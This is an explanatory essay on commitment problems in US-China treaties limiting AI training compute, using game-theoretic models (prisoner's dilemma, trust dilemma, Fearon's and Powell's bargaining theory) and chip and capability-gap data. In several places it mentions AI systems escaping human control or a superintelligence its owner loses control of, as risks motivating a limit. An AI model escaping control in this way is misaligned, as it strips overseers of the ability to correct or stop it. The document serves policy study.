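# Commitment Problems in International Agreements to Limit AI Training Runs

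## What a limit on training runs is, and why both sides might break it

An international limit on AI training runs would be an agreement between states that nobody under their control will train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Most writers on the subject have in mind a pact between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. Suppose that both governments sign one and cancel their planned runs above the limit. Neither can be sure that the other isn't carrying out such a run anyway, in a data centre that no outsider has inspected. Cheating might give a state a lead if its rival complies, and if its rival cheats, a state that complies loses time it may never make up. Each government knows that the other can follow this reasoning, so they may end up in an unrestrained race even though both would prefer a working limit.

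### Training runs and compute

A training run is the computation in which a developer fits a model to data or improves it by trial and feedback. A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. "Compute" means both this work and the chips that do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records of AI models, puts the training of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters at a time, at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that is about 36 trillion tokens.

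In training by trial and feedback, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and strengthens whatever led to success. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how much compute goes to the stages after the initial fitting to text, which include this kind of training. Those stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while the initial fitting's share would fall from 67% to 7%. On these figures, a limit that counted only the initial fitting would miss most of the compute used for training by late 2026.

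Large training runs are a candidate for regulation because they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need some 16,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months at full rated speed, which chips do not reach in practice. The world's AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and required over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). On that average, a hundred thousand H100-equivalents draw about 67 megawatts. Building a data centre also takes months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements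 to Limit Frontier AI*, gives about four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt centre.

An improved training method leaves no such trace, since it can spread through a conversation or a blog post. A cap on compute doesn't limit such methods, and Finke points out that AI would keep improving under one through better data and algorithms. Epoch AI's records support this. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4, yet scored 142 on the group's index of capabilities, against GPT-4's 126. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a run must be reported, needs approval or is banned. It therefore restrains only one input to progress. Proposals set the threshold at very different levels.

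The signatories need not agree on what the limit is meant to prevent. Finke's possible reasons include AI systems that escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction, as well as engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence, and unemployment. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add a domestic danger from artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

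### How far China trails, and who holds the chips

The temptation to cheat depends partly on who is ahead and by how much. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months to match the scores of American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it might grow to nine months. The article attributed this to tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and to American developers making it harder to distill their models,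 which means training other models on their outputs.

Other figures from the same year give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March, as The Next Web (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Stanford's number compares ratings on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers and their votes are converted into scores, much as game results are in chess. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means nothing on its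 own, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Even when voters only slightly prefer one model, the other can be many months behind on hard tasks.

A model's rank on a general index can also hide a large difference in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one such index in July 2026 but had slipped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

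Even estimates in months depend on how the gap is measured. New models arrive at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American score exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can count from the American model scoring just above, count from the one just below, or compare smooth curves through all the scores, and that counting from either neighbour distorts the gap. Dating models by public release also understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to that lead. This correction matters a good deal for a treaty, since a government worried about a secret advance cares about unreleased models too.

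The US also cares about what would happen if it stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the gap that matters is the one that would remain if the US slowed down, which depends on how much of China's capability is home-grown. ChinaTalk reports an estimate from IFP, an American think tank, that the leading US developers' compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation (training on the outputs of other models) cuts this by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months or so is close to the lag that Epoch AI observes, though ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as scarce.

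The compute advantage in that estimate is a factor of 16. ChinaTalk gives this as the ratio between the two countries' leading developers, including the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, whereas 80,000 Hours gives it as the ratio between the countries. One number is unlikely to fit both. The imbalance is clearly large. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. The Chinese company Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory to be China's binding constraint, because the country generates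 about twice as much electricity as the US but cannot turn the surplus into computing without those components.

Chip ownership is an imperfect guide to who could carry out a forbidden run, because most frontier developers rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Epoch AI did not begin publishing estimates of chip use by five leading developers until September 2026.

Outsiders do not know the size of the training runs behind the models that matter most to a treaty. Epoch AI's table, which stops at December 2025, lists Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as "Unknown" and labels its figures for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4 "Speculative". Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and Epoch AI labels its figures for several of these, including DeepSeek-R1, "Confident". The public record is thus better on Chinese runs than on American ones, and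 Chinese negotiators would have to rely on trust or spying to learn the American starting point.

### Four outcomes, two games

Each state faces four possible outcomes and places a value on each. T is the value of breakout, in which the state secretly trains above the limit while its rival holds back, and succeeds before the rival can respond. C is the value of mutual restraint, R is the value of mutual racing, and S is the value of restraint while the rival races. (R stands for racing here, though textbooks usually use it for the reward of mutual cooperation.) Defection means breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it.

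If both states prefer a limit to a race, C is greater than R for each of them. S is the lowest of the four values. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had the outcome that gives S in mind when he wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. T may or may not be greater than C. Suppose it is, with T = 12, C = 10, R = 1 and S = 0. Each cell lists the American value first.

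| | China keeps the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The US does better by racing whether China keeps the limit (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for China, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1 when they could have had 10. Even if the American government were certain that China would keep the limit, it would still cheat.

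Now lower T from 12 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | China keeps the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does best by holding back if the other holds back, but it still does best by racing if the other races. Both states holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will wait.

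How much doubt is too much? Let p be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that China keeps the limit. Restraint is then worth pC + (1 − p)S to the US, and racing pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint comes out ahead when

p > (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T)).

With the numbers in the second table, the required confidence is 1/9, or about 11%, so even a very suspicious government would comply. These numbers come from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (they fit its argument only if the column player's value is read first in each cell), and they seem too optimistic. The paper assumes that a state fears being at the mercy of an adversary above all else, yet in the table that outcome is only one point worse than a race. If S, the value of that outcome, is −20 instead, the required confidence rises to 21/29, or about 72%. A government that was 70% sure its rival would comply would then race out of fear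 alone, even though it most wanted a limit that both sides kept.

In an example from the same paper, the US believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. So the US builds one. It would have abstained if it had put the chance of China building one below 10%.

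People disagree about whether the real situation resembles the first table or the second. Katzke and Futerman argue for the second, starting from the usual argument for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres beforehand. The leap in capability would also have to be very fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of something stronger than any army would be a catastrophe for its owner too. These risks reduce the payoff from breaking out, so T falls below C.

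This argument works against someone who holds those assumptions, which is all it is meant to do. It includes no estimate of how likely loss of control is, so a leader who thinks the danger is slight can still rank T above C. The argument also doesn't cover the case in which AI improves gradually. Breakout would then look more like an ordinary commercial and military lead, with a modest prize and a modest danger, and nothing obvious would keep T below C.

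The two states may also value the outcomes differently, and the agreement is spoiled if even one of them values T above C. That state races whatever the other does, and the other, once it realises this, does better to race as well. But the dependence that ChinaTalk describes should lower the value of breakout for China and make S less frightening for the US, because a Chinese developer that secretly exceeded a limit while the Americans kept to it would have no larger American model to learn from.

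### The security dilemma and the missing enforcer

This kind of fear can reinforce itself, as the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in his classic account, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe, even when it plans no attack, and the others respond in kind. People Qian met in Washington wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that the US could get far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. None of them seemed to have a clear answer when she asked how far that was. It is hard for the Chinese government to tell whether the US is widening its lead so that it can slow down later or because it intends to win.

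Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder where states can distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a project that large, but the chips and data centers that could train a model just above a limit can also train one just below it, or answer customers' questions.

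Private parties who distrust each other can still make deals because institutions protect them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a buyer who can deal with an unknown seller because there is a state-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection law, with a central authority to enforce contracts. Two great powers have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only with their consent, and its judgments are enforced by the UN Security Council, where the US and China each hold a veto. Police can enforce a domestic court's rulings, but using force to make a nuclear-armed state comply would risk the war that the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

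The two governments lack a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others believe because keeping it will be in the maker's interest or breaking it will be impossible. Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a deal that both sides prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Better communication does not solve this problem. Dafoe and colleagues observe that each player in the prisoner's dilemma already knows everything about the game and still defects. One solution is a conditional commitment: if the US could bind itself to hold back exactly when China does, China would prefer to hold back too. The difficulty is making the commitment binding. An announcement is not enough, even in the trust dilemma, because a state that has already decided to race still wants its rival to comply and will promise restraint in the same words as an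 honest state.

Players who deal with each other repeatedly can partly make up for the lack of an enforcer, because a player who cheats for an immediate gain will be trusted less later. Assuming that signatories cannot shut down one another's data centres, Finke expects reputation to be the main thing that holds great powers to a limit. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, and that this is uncertain. A government that expected breakout to settle the rivalry permanently would have little reason to care what its rival thought of it afterwards.

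## Finding what blocks a deal both sides would prefer

Reputation can protect a deal only if both states want one, and some influential Americans have argued for racing instead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman quote both and reply that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a deal but mistrust blocks it. Someone who thinks winning is worth the risk may not believe such a deal exists.

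### Whether winning is worth the risk

We can use a few symbols to show which beliefs separate the two camps. Suppose a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 1, because it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the state to impose its preferred outcomes permanently. It values both its rival's sole possession and a loss of human control at 0, since Katzke and Futerman count them as equally bad. It values mutual restraint at c, between 0 and 1. Building superintelligence leads to loss of control with probability q, and the state would win a race with probability w.

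If the state breaks out alone, it gets the prize unless it loses control, so T = 1 − q. In a race it must also finish first, so R = (1 − q)w. If it holds back while the rival builds, it gets S = 0. An American official might put q at 10% and w at 70%. Then T = 0.9 and R = 0.63, and the type of game depends on c.

| Value of mutual restraint (c) | Order of preference | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | restraint, breakout, race | trust dilemma |
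| Between 0.63 and 0.9 | breakout, restraint, race | prisoner's dilemma |
| Below 0.63 | breakout, race, restraint | deadlock |

In a deadlock the state would rather race than have a limit that both sides keep, and better inspections wouldn't change its mind.

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from the assumption that states want security more than dominance, a view known as defensive realism. A secure state then already has most of what it wants, so c is close to 1. At c = 0.95, a 6% chance of losing control is enough to make cheating unattractive. But probably not everyone who favours racing thinks this way. Katzke and Futerman also quote Dario Amodei's hope, from 2024, that a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and so an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone with that hope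 values dominance for what it could do for democracy, and might put c at 0.6 without being especially afraid of China.

The value of q may also depend on how the system is built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which already leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and the authors add that a race would draw people away from that work. If so, q is higher in a race than in a careful project, and R is lower than the formula implies. This is a good argument against preferring a race to a limit, but a weaker one against cheating, because a state that builds in secret while its rival holds back can be somewhat more careful.

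Because a rival might attack to prevent a decisive advantage, Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war: China does not realise what superintelligence would mean, the US hides how close it is, or China thinks it is likely enough to win. They object to each. If China does not realise what is at stake, it is not racing, so the US has no reason to hurry. Satellites, power consumption and spies make secrecy unlikely. And if China has a good chance of winning, the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety. The first objection is incomplete, because a Chinese company could come near superintelligence for commercial reasons before the leadership in Beijing thought of it as a weapon. An American government could reasonably worry about that.

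If the trust dilemma is nonetheless the right description, it is puzzling that the two governments haven't agreed already. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, thinks it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, since they can talk to each other. They could still fail to agree because neither can see the other's payoffs. A Chinese official can't tell whether Washington puts c at 0.95 or 0.6, and Washington would claim 0.95 in both cases.

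### The bargaining range

Fearon's article is about war, but his starting point applies to any contest that uses up resources, including a technology race. War destroys lives and money, and both sides know beforehand that it will. Whatever division of territory the fighting produces, both would have been better off agreeing to it at the start and avoiding the losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two states could not find such an agreement. Fearon criticizes the usual accounts of the security dilemma for leaving this out, since it is not enough that no world government forbids war or that one state's weapons frighten another.

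Let the prize be worth 1, and let A win a contest with probability p. The contest costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, or p − a, from the contest, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Now let them divide the prize peacefully, with x for A and 1 − x for B. A prefers this if x > p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which is the same as x < p + b. Both therefore prefer any share for A between

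p − a and p + b.

This is the bargaining range. It is a + b wide, so it exists whenever the contest costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance at all of it. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In an AI race, the prize might be influence over how the world uses advanced AI. A treaty would determine x through each side's compute allowance, access to chips or share of the profits. A shared danger counts as a cost. Suppose the US would win a race 70% of the time, each side would spend 0.05 on it, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The US then expects 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.58 from racing, and China expects 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.22. Both would prefer a deal that gives the US a share between 0.58 and 0.78. Without the danger of catastrophe,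 that range would be half as wide.

If the United States expects a 70% chance of winning the race, it will refuse a limit that treats it and its rival as equals. It might still accept a limit that left it ahead, though outsiders may conclude from the refusal that it prefers racing to any limit.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the prize is divisible, and that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. A leader who prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half may find no split acceptable. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he allows that Hitler may have been. Superintelligence could make this preference more common. If half of the influence is worth little while a rival holds the other half, and all of it would mean permanent safety, then the second half is worth more than the first. If a leader believes this,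 the deadlock is real, and changing the terms will not help unless the shared danger is large.

### Secrets and bluffing

Optimism can leave no deal that both sides prefer to racing. Suppose the US thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race, while China puts its own chances at 60%. They can't both be right, since only one can win. If racing would do each side harm worth 0.1 of the prize, the US wants at least 0.7 of the prize and China at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole prize. No deal is acceptable to both whenever their two estimates add up to more than 1 + a + b, where a and b are the harm racing would do to each side.

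Rational governments could hold such conflicting estimates only if each knew something the other did not. Fearon takes this from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. The two governments could then share what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal, but Fearon argues that a state often gains by exaggerating or hiding its strength.

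His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians would not have believed mere claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them prevent a Japanese victory.

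An American developer with a strong unreleased model puts its government in a similar position. American negotiators give away part of the lead if they explain how the model became so good, but if they don't, China bargains as though the lead were smaller than it is. China might likewise hide an improvement in training methods for fear that the US would tighten its chip controls in response.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, is more hopeful about such cases, and concludes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. Similarly, an AI developer can publish the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem without revealing the model that found it. Skill at breaking into computers is harder to prove, because a rival can repair any flaw that a demonstration exposes.

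States can also agree on their chances of winning a contest and still fail to make a deal, because one of them doesn't know how much the other wants to avoid the contest. Suppose the US and China agree that each has an even chance of winning a race for a prize worth 1, and that racing would do the US 0.1 worth of harm. The harm to China would be 0.1 if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is easy to control and 0.4 if they are frightened of it, and the US considers both equally likely. China would accept an American demand for 0.6 of the prize in either case, but a demand for 0.9 only if it is frightened. With the larger demand, the US gets 0.9 half the time and the 0.4 it can expect from a race the other half. That averages 0.65, which is better than 0.6, so the US makes the larger demand. Half the time the result is a race, even though there were deals both sides would have preferred.

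The US would learn nothing from China saying that it isn't frightened, because China would say so whether or not it was true, since a show of indifference brings better terms. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon finds that such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state needs to send a costly signal, an act with drawbacks large enough to deter a state with other intentions. Building weapons is one of Fearon's examples. The nearest equivalent in AI is building data centres, which also brings the race closer.

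Some disagreements about AI don't come from secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that experts are divided over how hard superintelligence would be to control, and much of that argument is public, among people who can read the same papers. In Fearon's terms, this is bounded rationality, where people reason differently about a problem too complicated for any of them. He suspects that it may explain disagreements about military power better than private information does. If rational leaders inferred strength from toughness, they should become less confident of winning when a rival refuses to back down in a crisis, but he knows of no clear case in which they did.

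Exchanging secrets would not settle this kind of disagreement, but a bargaining range can still exist when the two sides disagree about the danger. If the US saw no danger in the earlier example and China still saw 10%, the US would want at least 0.65 and China would concede up to 0.78. The problem would be keeping the deal. For a government that sees no danger, q is zero and T is 1, so it gains by breaking out alone however highly it values restraint.

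### When one side expects to grow weaker

Two states that would both prefer a deal may still fail to make one if the balance of power between them is about to change. This can happen even when each knows the odds, the costs and what the other wants.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the prize in both periods. Side A's chance of winning is 0.7 now and will be 0.2 in the second period. Side A might be a follower that can disable the leader's data centres now, but not once the leader's new AI system defends them. It might also be today's leader, if a pause would let the follower overtake it.

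If A acts now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B needs to offer no more than that. Waiting therefore gives A at most 1.1, so A acts now.

The contest gives B 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the two sides together get 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would do better than by fighting if B gave A the first prize and kept a promise to give it between 0.3 and 0.5 of the second. But even if B is sincere when it makes the promise, it can get away with giving A only 0.1 when the promise comes due, and A knows this from the start.

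The example assumes that B drives the hardest bargain it can. If A could instead extract every possible concession in the second period, it would get 0.3, because B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting and would not accept less. A would then be indifferent between fighting now and waiting. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.1 instead of 0.2, even the most generous terms B would still honour would leave A with 1.2, so A would fight however the two bargained.

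Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of conflict to this one mechanism and argues that the shift in power must be both large and rapid. The example shows why. Before the shift, B can offer A at most the whole of the current prize. A already expects 0.7 of it from fighting, so B has only 0.3 left to compensate A for its coming weakness. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could still insist on 0.4 in the second period. Together with the whole of the first prize, that would make peace worth 1.4 to A, and it would wait. If A's chance falls by more than 0.3, B can't offer enough before the shift. A slower decline gives B more opportunities to compensate A while A is still strong enough to insist on it.

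What counts as large depends on how long the winner keeps the prize. If the winner took eleven periods instead of two, a fall of just over 0.03 before the second period would be enough to make A fight, because A would lose that much in each of the ten that remained. Fearon gets the same result for a contest over an endless series of prizes. Let δ be the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, let the rising state's chance of winning go from p₁ to p₂, and let c here stand for the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks if

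δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For a patient state, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero and even a small shift is enough to block a deal. This makes AI agreements harder to reach if superintelligence would permanently settle the rivalry. It matters less if AI improves gradually and leads last only months.

The declining state in this account fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Before 1914, Austria and Germany expected a stronger Russia to press its interests in the Balkans, and Fearon argues that a Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. An American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with China would meet the same objection, even from Chinese leaders who thought well of the president who made it. Rising states have sometimes eased such fears by giving away part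 of the source of their new strength.

### Advantages of going first

A large advantage to whoever moves first can make promises fail even if the balance of power isn't changing. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

Suppose a state wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other does, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.6 of the prize not to attack, and together that is more than the whole prize. In general, no peaceful division is stable when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If attacking first raises the chance of winning only to 0.55, and going second lowers it to 0.45,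 each side will accept 0.45 of the prize and a deal is possible.

AI could create an advantage to striking first if a cyberattack on a rival's data centres also disabled the systems it would need to retaliate. Each government would then have a reason to attack when tensions rose, even if it had been content with the treaty a week earlier.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Europe's powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and lived at peace, and their leaders did not conclude that one side would attack regardless of any agreement. He thinks it more plausible that the fear of a first strike narrows the range of deals both sides would prefer to war, which leaves less room for bluffing and error. The European example is less reassuring for AI because the technology may change a good deal between the signing of a treaty and the first crisis.

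He also points out that "offensive advantage" can mean that fighting becomes more decisive, with total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival would then be more reluctant to fight. The trust dilemma relies on a similar fear, that an all-or-nothing contest could destroy the state that starts it.

### Concessions that shift the balance

Sometimes the deal itself shifts power from one side to the other. Suppose the US offered China more advanced chips in return for a verified limit on training runs. The chips would make the limit more attractive to China, but they would also shorten the time China needed for a forbidden run if it later left the deal. With that ability, China might demand better terms. So the US may refuse to offer chips it would otherwise have been willing to trade for the limit.

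In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to the Winter War. Fearon suggests that both sides might have avoided the war if Stalin had been able to commit to demanding nothing more.

He adds that the problem can lead to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in power. If the two sides can trade in small enough pieces, they can adjust the terms as they go. A government can do this with chips by shipping a few thousand and seeing what happens. But nobody can usefully hand over a tenth of a trained model, and once a rival has a copy, the owner cannot take it back. By this reasoning, chips are safer to bargain with than models or training methods.

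### Prizes that only one side can hold

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Likewise, two states can't each hold a decisive strategic advantage over the other. If only first place matters, there may be no division within the bargaining range that a treaty could specify.

Fearon finds the indivisibility of some issues the least convincing of his explanations for war. Most disputes involve several issues, and a state that gives way on one can ask for money or concessions on another. The US bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Two claimants can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Two states could build superintelligence jointly, or agree that nobody builds it and divide the gains from weaker AI.

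Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1. A would win a fight for it with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Both would be better off by 0.1 if they instead drew lots for the whole prize, with a 70% chance for A. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so it would refuse to honour the result. The lottery solves the problem of dividing the prize, but the states have no way to make the loser accept the outcome. A joint project to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if one partner could seize the system at the end.

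### Why repeated dealings may not help

States that expect to meet again can punish a broken promise. Suppose the two states face the prisoner's dilemma every year, and next year's payoff counts for δ times this year's. (Economists call δ the discount factor.) Each keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then races for good. Keeping the limit is worth C in every year, or C/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings T once and R in every later year, or T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiply both by 1 − δ, and restraint pays if C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which is the same as

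δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With T = 12, C = 10 and R = 1, the discount factor has to be at least 2/11, or about 0.18, so even a very short-sighted government would comply.

This depends on there being a next year in which the victim can still retaliate. Fearon makes the point with his gunslingers, who cannot rely on repetition because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead. Suppose a breakout has a probability d of giving the cheater a decisive strategic advantage, after which it collects T every year and no longer fears punishment. The condition becomes

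δ(1 − d) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the same payoffs, repetition cannot sustain restraint at any discount factor below 1 once d reaches 9/11, about 82%. If restraint is worth 7 instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 55%. Reputation therefore matters more if a government doubts that a single secret run could settle everything.

Powell describes another way peace can fail, which is when states expect deterring an attack to cost more than eliminating the threat. Suppose that two states divide a yearly prize of 1 equally, but each must spend 0.2 a year on spare data centres and defences in case the other cheats. Each then gets 3 over ten years of peace. If they fight instead, each spends 1 for an even chance of taking all ten prizes, with no need for defences afterwards. Fighting is worth 4 on average, so each prefers it. Similarly, the cost of staying ready to resume the AI race can ruin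 a treaty even if the other side would have kept it.

### What happens in the laboratory

The political scientist Kai Quek has tested the two main mechanisms, private information and commitment problems, in laboratory experiments that separated their effects. Participants bargained for money under payoffs structured like those in the formal models. In the commitment problem, a player could lose money because the other went back on a deal. This sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference.

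Quek argues that the models depend on the structure of the payoffs, not their size, so the experiments can be informative even though losing a few dollars is unlike losing a war. A case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War provides a check outside the laboratory. The result about private information applies to bargaining under a coming shift in power, and does not suggest that secrets are harmless between states whose relative strength is stable. But for two governments that expect AI to change the balance of power between them, the experiments are a reason to worry about broken promises before bluffs.

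### Questions that identify the obstacle

Imagining the obstacles removed one at a time can show which one blocks a deal. If both governments would sign once an outside power could force each of them to comply, then a deal both prefer exists and the problem is commitment. If they would still refuse, but would sign after an honest look at each other's best models, plans and fears, the problem is probably private information. If they would refuse even then, the terms are probably wrong or one side is in a deadlock. Offering the reluctant state a larger share would show which. A state that turns down every share short of the whole either would rather gamble or believes that the prize cannot be divided.

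When the problem is commitment, the next question is when a state would gain by breaking the deal. If it would gain by cheating tomorrow, with nothing else changed, the problem is a first-mover advantage or an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If it would keep the deal for now and break it after pulling ahead, its rival has the declining state's problem, and the size and speed of the expected shift in power matter more than either side's present intentions. If it would be tempted only after the other side has made its concessions, smaller and more gradual concessions may be enough to keep the deal in place.

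If a state would gain by cheating even when its rival is certain to comply, evidence of compliance won't be enough, and somebody also has to make cheating worse for the cheater. Otherwise, each state mainly needs evidence that the other is complying. Reputation has some force if the victim of a successful breakout could still punish the cheater a year later, but very little if it could not.

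## Learning from arms agreements that held and arms agreements that were broken

Evidence of compliance was also the main difficulty in the arms agreements of the twentieth century. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, is the classic account of why rivals attempt such agreements. It describes arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the destruction if war comes anyway, and spend less on preparing for it. Two states that would each like to dominate the other can still both want to avoid a war that starts because one mistook an exercise for an attack.

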